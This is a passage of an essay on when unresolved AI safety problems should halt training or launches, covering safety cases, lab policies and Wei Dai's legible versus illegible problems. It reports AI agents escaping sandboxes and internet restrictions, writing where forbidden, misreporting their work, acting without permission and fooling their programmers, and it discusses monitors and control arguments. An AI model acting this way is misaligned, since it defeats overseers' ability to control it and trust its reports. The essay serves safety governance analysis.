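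| Does an approach stand or fall by it? (Christiano) | Yes for AIs that act only on proofs, no for trained ones | People may build AI by a different approach |
| Would mistakes go unnoticed? (Yudkowsky) | Possibly, if they changed the AI's goals | Some wrong goals show up in behaviour, and some false beliefs stay hidden |
| Do AI researchers find it important? (Dewey) | Mostly not | A field may ignore good work that does not fit its methods |
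| Has it caused trouble in weaker systems? (Karnofsky and Dewey) | Not so far | The first trouble may come too late to repair |

Steinhardt described his test as looking for a "small cut", a set of difficulties such that every route to a solution passes through at least one of them. He later added that he had not been expressing his own view of the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky preferred to work backwards from what a finished Friendly AI would need, which requires a fairly good picture of the finished AI. In 2013 he pictured something like theorem-proving at the core of self-modification, with probabilistic reasoning around it. The Löbian obstacle fit naturally into that picture, but the systems companies went on to build had no such core.

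Steinhardt's test came closest to the right answer for the narrow problem, and did so early. Armstrong found a way around the obstacle, without solving the problem as stated, in the same year Yudkowsky announced the paper. This qualifies the premise that nobody can judge a problem's importance without understanding it.

One design that avoids a problem and still does the job is enough to show that the problem is inessential, but a long, unsuccessful search for such a design is weak evidence that none exists. Avoiding one difficulty can also introduce another. Demski and colleagues avoided Löb's theorem by replacing proofs with probabilities, but they then had to assume that the agent would coordinate with its later self, an assumption they could not justify.

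## Which unresolved problems should stop a launch, and which do in practice?

MIRI had no system to launch, so nobody ever had to decide whether the Löbian obstacle should stop a launch. AI companies now face such decisions every few months, with models that have known faults and some behaviour that nobody can fully explain. Whether an open problem should stop a launch depends on the standard the company has to meet.

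### From a proof to a stated risk

The standards that people have proposed run from very strict to fairly loose.

| Standard | What the developer needs | When an unexplained problem stops the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety | A mathematical proof that the system will behave safely | Whenever the proof depends on it |
| Positive knowledge that the ground is safe | Good reason to believe that nothing in the plan is fatal | Whenever nobody can show that it is harmless |
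| Safety case | A structured argument with evidence and a list of remaining doubts | When it undermines a claim that the argument needs |
| Stated maximum risk | An estimate of the risk that is below an agreed limit | When it pushes the estimate above the limit |

Even a proof leaves something to judgement, since it covers nothing that its definitions leave out.

If a project sets a maximum acceptable risk, the decision to launch depends mostly on the risk estimate. Suppose a design has a 10% chance of disaster from problems its developers understand, plus one unexplained problem that they think has a 30% chance of being fatal. The total risk is 37% (1 − 0.9 × 0.7), which is below a limit of 50% but above a limit of 5%. If the unexplained problem really has a 60% chance of being fatal, the total is 64%, which is above both limits. Developers who don't understand the problem will struggle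 to tell whether its risk is 30% or 60%.

### What Yudkowsky would accept

In 2002, Yudkowsky's rule was not to proceed until he knew positively that the ground was safe. By 2022 he was asking for much less. In a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, he wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He denied that he was demanding provable safety, an AI with exactly human values, or absolute certainty. He also dismissed trolley problems, which are puzzles about whom to sacrifice, as "not an interesting subproblem".

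The offer applied only to an AI that could carry out an enormous task that would stop anyone else from building a lethal AGI. He expected that two years after the leading project became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. Refusing a 50% risk would therefore leave humanity facing a higher one. A company that wants to release a slightly better coding assistant cannot use this argument.

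He still wanted "justifiable cause to believe" that the AI would not kill everyone. As Nesov had argued in 2008, a developer can't honestly put a design's chance of killing a billion people at 40% rather than 99% without knowing where the other 60% comes from.

A looser limit may not save much work. Yudkowsky thought that practically all the difficulty lay in bringing the risk of death below near certainty, and that reaching 5% would then take only slightly more effort. If so, a developer who can justify "under 50%" already understands most of what it takes to justify "under 5%". But someone who expects safety to improve gradually would expect a 50% limit to allow a launch with many problems unresolved.

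He also did not think that testing could easily replace understanding, because some problems may first appear in systems that are already dangerous. One example is an AI's ability to fool its programmers by behaving well. He argued that if this problem appears about as early as the typical one, about half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear after an AI can already fool its programmers.

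He did give up his 2004 demand to use only algorithms whose success he could explain. In 2022 he wrote that he no longer cared how a solution worked. A design with unexplained parts could now pass, as long as somebody had good grounds for trusting the whole.

### How a safety case treats a doubt

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long had to justify their systems without proving them safe. One way is to write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean only that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

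The argument divides a main claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. A doubt can be that the evidence may be wrong or that it may not support the claim. An unexplained finding becomes a doubt when somebody can name a claim that would fail if the worst plausible explanation were true. If no claim would fail, the finding does not affect the argument, however puzzling it is.

The same finding can therefore be minor in one safety case and essential in another. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments a developer can make: that the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy although it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. Suppose a model sometimes lies about what it has done and nobody knows why. This hardly matters if the model is too weak to do serious damage,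 but it matters a great deal if the developer argues that the model can be trusted. It may also affect an argument from control if the people in control depend on the model's own reports.

Suppose a company wants to train a model on a million tasks in a sealed test environment. Its main claim is that no agent can get out, and none did in 3,000 trial tasks. A common statistical rule of thumb, dividing three by the number of trials, gives 95% confidence that the escape rate is below 1 in 1,000. But a rate just under that would still produce nearly 1,000 escapes in a million tasks. Because the trials are not enough to support its claim, the company also argues that its engineers have closed every connection to the outside.

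A reviewer then notices that in six of the trials, an agent left a file in a storage area that agents should only be able to read. Nothing bad came of it. But if agents can write where the design forbids it, the engineers have misunderstood their own system, and a connection that they believe is closed may be open. They have several ways to deal with this doubt:

- They can explain the files. Perhaps they find a logging program that lets agents write there, reproduce the effect on purpose and fix the program. If this accounts for only five of the six files, the doubt remains.
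- They can remove the storage area. Agents can then no longer use it to pass messages, but whatever allowed them to write there may still allow something worse.
- They can physically disconnect the machines from the internet. The claim about escape no longer depends on the storage area, so the files need not delay this run. The company cannot reuse the argument for a run with a connection.
- They can accept the doubt, record who accepted it and set a limit on the possible damage. The limit is only credible if it does not depend on the part of the system they have misunderstood.

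Running more trials without seeing another file would prove little. If agents leave such files once in 500 tasks, 500 trials in a row will still be clean about 37% of the time. It also isn't enough that the files did no harm, since NASA came to accept the foam by that same reasoning.

A safety case also has the weakness that it can list only the doubts somebody has raised, and the people who know the system best are usually the ones who want to launch it.

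### What has stopped developers

AI companies began publishing rules about dangerous models in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes these policies as ways to keep risks "at an acceptable level". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets two main thresholds. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, so missing safeguards can stop research as well as a launch. "Sufficiently" is not a numerical limit, and OpenAI's leaders may reject their safety advisers' recommendations.

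Anthropic once had a stricter rule, a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Under the old pledge, a lack of adequate safeguards was enough to require a pause, even without a known harm. Whether the same lack stops work under the new policy depends on how close Anthropic's rivals are, which is the same reasoning as Legg's argument about finishing second.

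OpenAI's decisions over the following months show more directly what makes a company stop. In August it suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards. The company said it was keeping its largest planned run on hold for longer to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

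OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the slowdown. One was a known harm, the break-in at Hugging Face. The other was "preliminary evidence" that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to Astra because it "may have" that ability. An unconfirmed danger was therefore enough to delay research, with many tasks on hold until their systems met the new requirements.

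The pause did not delay the launch for long. According to *Path to Astra*, a post OpenAI published in September, the large training run resumed on 28 August, and the company concluded by 1 September that Astra did reach the threshold. It began releasing the model two days later, with restrictions on its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI had held up work over a suspected danger while it lacked safeguards. Once it believed it had them, it released the model even though the danger was now confirmed.

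The August changes included a rule close to Yudkowsky's burden of proof. According to Help Net Security, when OpenAI's monitoring system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The staff who let agents keep using a message board in June had no such deadline. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

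The new arrangements soon failed to stop a training run promptly. On 20 September, an agent in training got round OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Tom's Hardware reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic "kill switch" failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

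OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any other use of them with tools. It would resume only when it was "confident" that it had additional safeguards and alignment improvements. The trigger was a known event, but it was a question to a chatbot, not a catastrophe. The failed switch was more serious because it contradicted something the engineers had relied on, as a crash in OpenBSD would.

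OpenAI had a more ordinary reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She also said it was more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI had measured these faults and did not need to know their cause to see that the model had got worse. The company hoped to train new models from the same base.

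Measured faults do not always stop a release. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 5.5 had tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of a task it could not otherwise complete, but released the model anyway.

### OpenAI's move towards safety cases

OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a major reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

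The guidelines address the problem of doubts that nobody raises. As Bu Shuqing explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, someone outside the group that wrote the safety case must write an "objection report". This person looks for holes in the argument and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run, whereas at NASA one manager could lift the launch constraint on the O-rings by himself.

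The guidelines also cover problems discovered after training has begun. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case, OpenAI should immediately start the procedure for pausing every affected run, even if the problem has caused no harm. After a serious incident, researchers should look for the cause by repeating parts of the training with selected changes, and publish what they find.

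This is the closest any of these companies has come to treating an unexplained problem as a reason to stop, but the rules have large gaps. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of the model. The reviewers are OpenAI's own executives, and the company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

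David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned soon afterwards. In an essay that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that the problem went deeper than specific rules, to their culture. He was arguing for reform, but he had seen how OpenAI prepared its launches. If he is right, an objection report may become another form that a team fills in after it has already made its decision.

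OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, explains how the company's standard changes as a model moves towards release. During training, OpenAI "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it depends mainly on isolating and monitoring the model. It now trains its leading models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. As a model gains access to more of the world, the case for its safety has to rest more on its own good behaviour, and it must pass a safety review before each new stage. Under this scheme, an unexplained lie might not stop training in a sealed environment, but it could stop the model from entering ordinary use.

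OpenAI has also said it does not intend to build AI that improves itself fully autonomously until it knows how to do so safely. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes a September post in which the company wrote that nobody should pursue such self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". This resembles the rule of 2002, but it covers only one kind of AI and leaves "safely" undefined.

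A later proposal would apply the same kind of condition to the whole industry. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from 1 December, reports that OpenAI wants developers to show they have adequate safeguards at each of a series of shared thresholds before they proceed. The first check would be how well people can monitor the model. According to the summary, OpenAI has not settled where the threshold lies or what would count as passing, the same points on which the early writers disagreed.

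### Problems that leaders cannot see

All of OpenAI's decisions in 2026 followed something that its staff had noticed and could explain to an executive. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing participant in these debates, had warned about this kind of decision-making in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai called a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it, and "illegible" if it is obscure, hard to grasp or in a common blind spot. Specialists may understand an illegible problem fairly well while the people who approve a launch consider it minor or have never heard of it.

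Dai expected leaders to hold back an AI while they could see an unsolved problem, which he called a legible one. Solving that problem removes their reason to wait, so the launch comes sooner and leaves less time for the problems they cannot see. He concluded that work on highly legible problems might do little good or even cause harm, much like work that makes AI more capable. He thought that making an illegible problem legible would be almost as good as solving it.

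Wei Dai's examples of legible problems included models that help terrorists build biological weapons. His follow-up post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, lists illegible ones, including the need for an AI to be competent at philosophy if people are to rely on it for safety research. *Wei Dai's Shortform* adds the welfare of AI systems, which may depend on understanding consciousness, as Yudkowsky's nonperson predicate did. Dai thinks at least one risk of this kind probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a long pause, perhaps of several decades.

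The argument depends heavily on whether leaders would wait for the visible problem to be solved before launching. Suppose there is one visible problem and one hidden problem, each fatal if unsolved, and researchers have a 5% chance of solving the hidden one each year. Extra work on the visible problem would solve it in year 6 instead of year 10. If leaders wait for the solution, the extra work brings the launch forward, and the chance that the hidden problem is solved by then falls from 40% to 26%. If they would launch in year 6 regardless, the extra work raises the chance of a good outcome from zero to 26%. On these invented numbers, the extra work lowers the overall chance of a good outcome only if leaders are more than about 66% likely to wait.

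Several readers doubted Dai's assumption that these problems would stop a launch. One called it the "halt assumption" and pointed out that the Pentagon had announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competitive pressure to make companies deploy a system even if everybody could see that it had a 20% chance of a catastrophic flaw. Dai answered that his argument could be restated to cover only the problems that are likely to delay a launch. The restated argument holds, but it may apply to rather few problems.

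The events of 2026 partly support each side. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of visible faults, and would presumably have released it in October if someone had quickly found a way to train them out. But Anthropic's release of Opus 5.5 shows that leaders can also launch a model despite a known fault.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thought Dai's worry was close to the right one but slightly off. He was less concerned about false confidence than about solutions to legible problems that make the illegible ones worse. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they like. A model trained this way may learn to give answers that its raters like even when the raters are wrong. Wentworth was also suspicious of arguments against an improvement on the grounds that other people will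 respond badly to it.

In a footnote, Dai discussed an objection from Paul Christiano that a visible problem may have to be solved before a hidden one can be, so researchers might have to learn to align today's models before they can align much more capable ones. Another reader argued that the best time to work on a danger is just before AI becomes capable of it, when researchers can demonstrate it in experiments. The danger will also be legible by then, so researchers who avoided it for being legible would miss the best opportunity to solve it. Both replies assume that the important problems become visible in time. Dai was more pessimistic about the philosophical ones, which may never cause an incident that anybody recognises.

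One sceptic suggested leaving most of the philosophical problems until after AGI arrives, provided that people can still correct it. Dai worried that people might use that power badly, because morality itself is unsolved. The sceptic partly agreed, and imagined public pressure forcing an AI to replace right answers with wrong ones. Deferring the problems therefore requires both the ability to correct an AI and somebody who can recognise which changes are corrections.

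The same sceptic complained that Dai's original post contained no examples and suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reasons. If legible problems are usually the important ones, Dai's advice would draw scarce researchers away from urgent work. Dai replied that an example of a real but illegible problem would not seem real to most readers. That may be true, but a problem that does not matter would not seem real to them either, so the reply gives a company no way to decide which obscure warnings should delay a launch.

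In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai considered a less laborious approach that came out of the discussion. Instead of explaining each hidden problem, researchers could try to convince leaders that such problems probably exist, and that it is therefore very risky to base deployment decisions on the visible ones alone. Taken literally, this argument would rule out every launch. A more workable version would require wider safety margins and more reversible steps as AI becomes more powerful, even when no problems are known.
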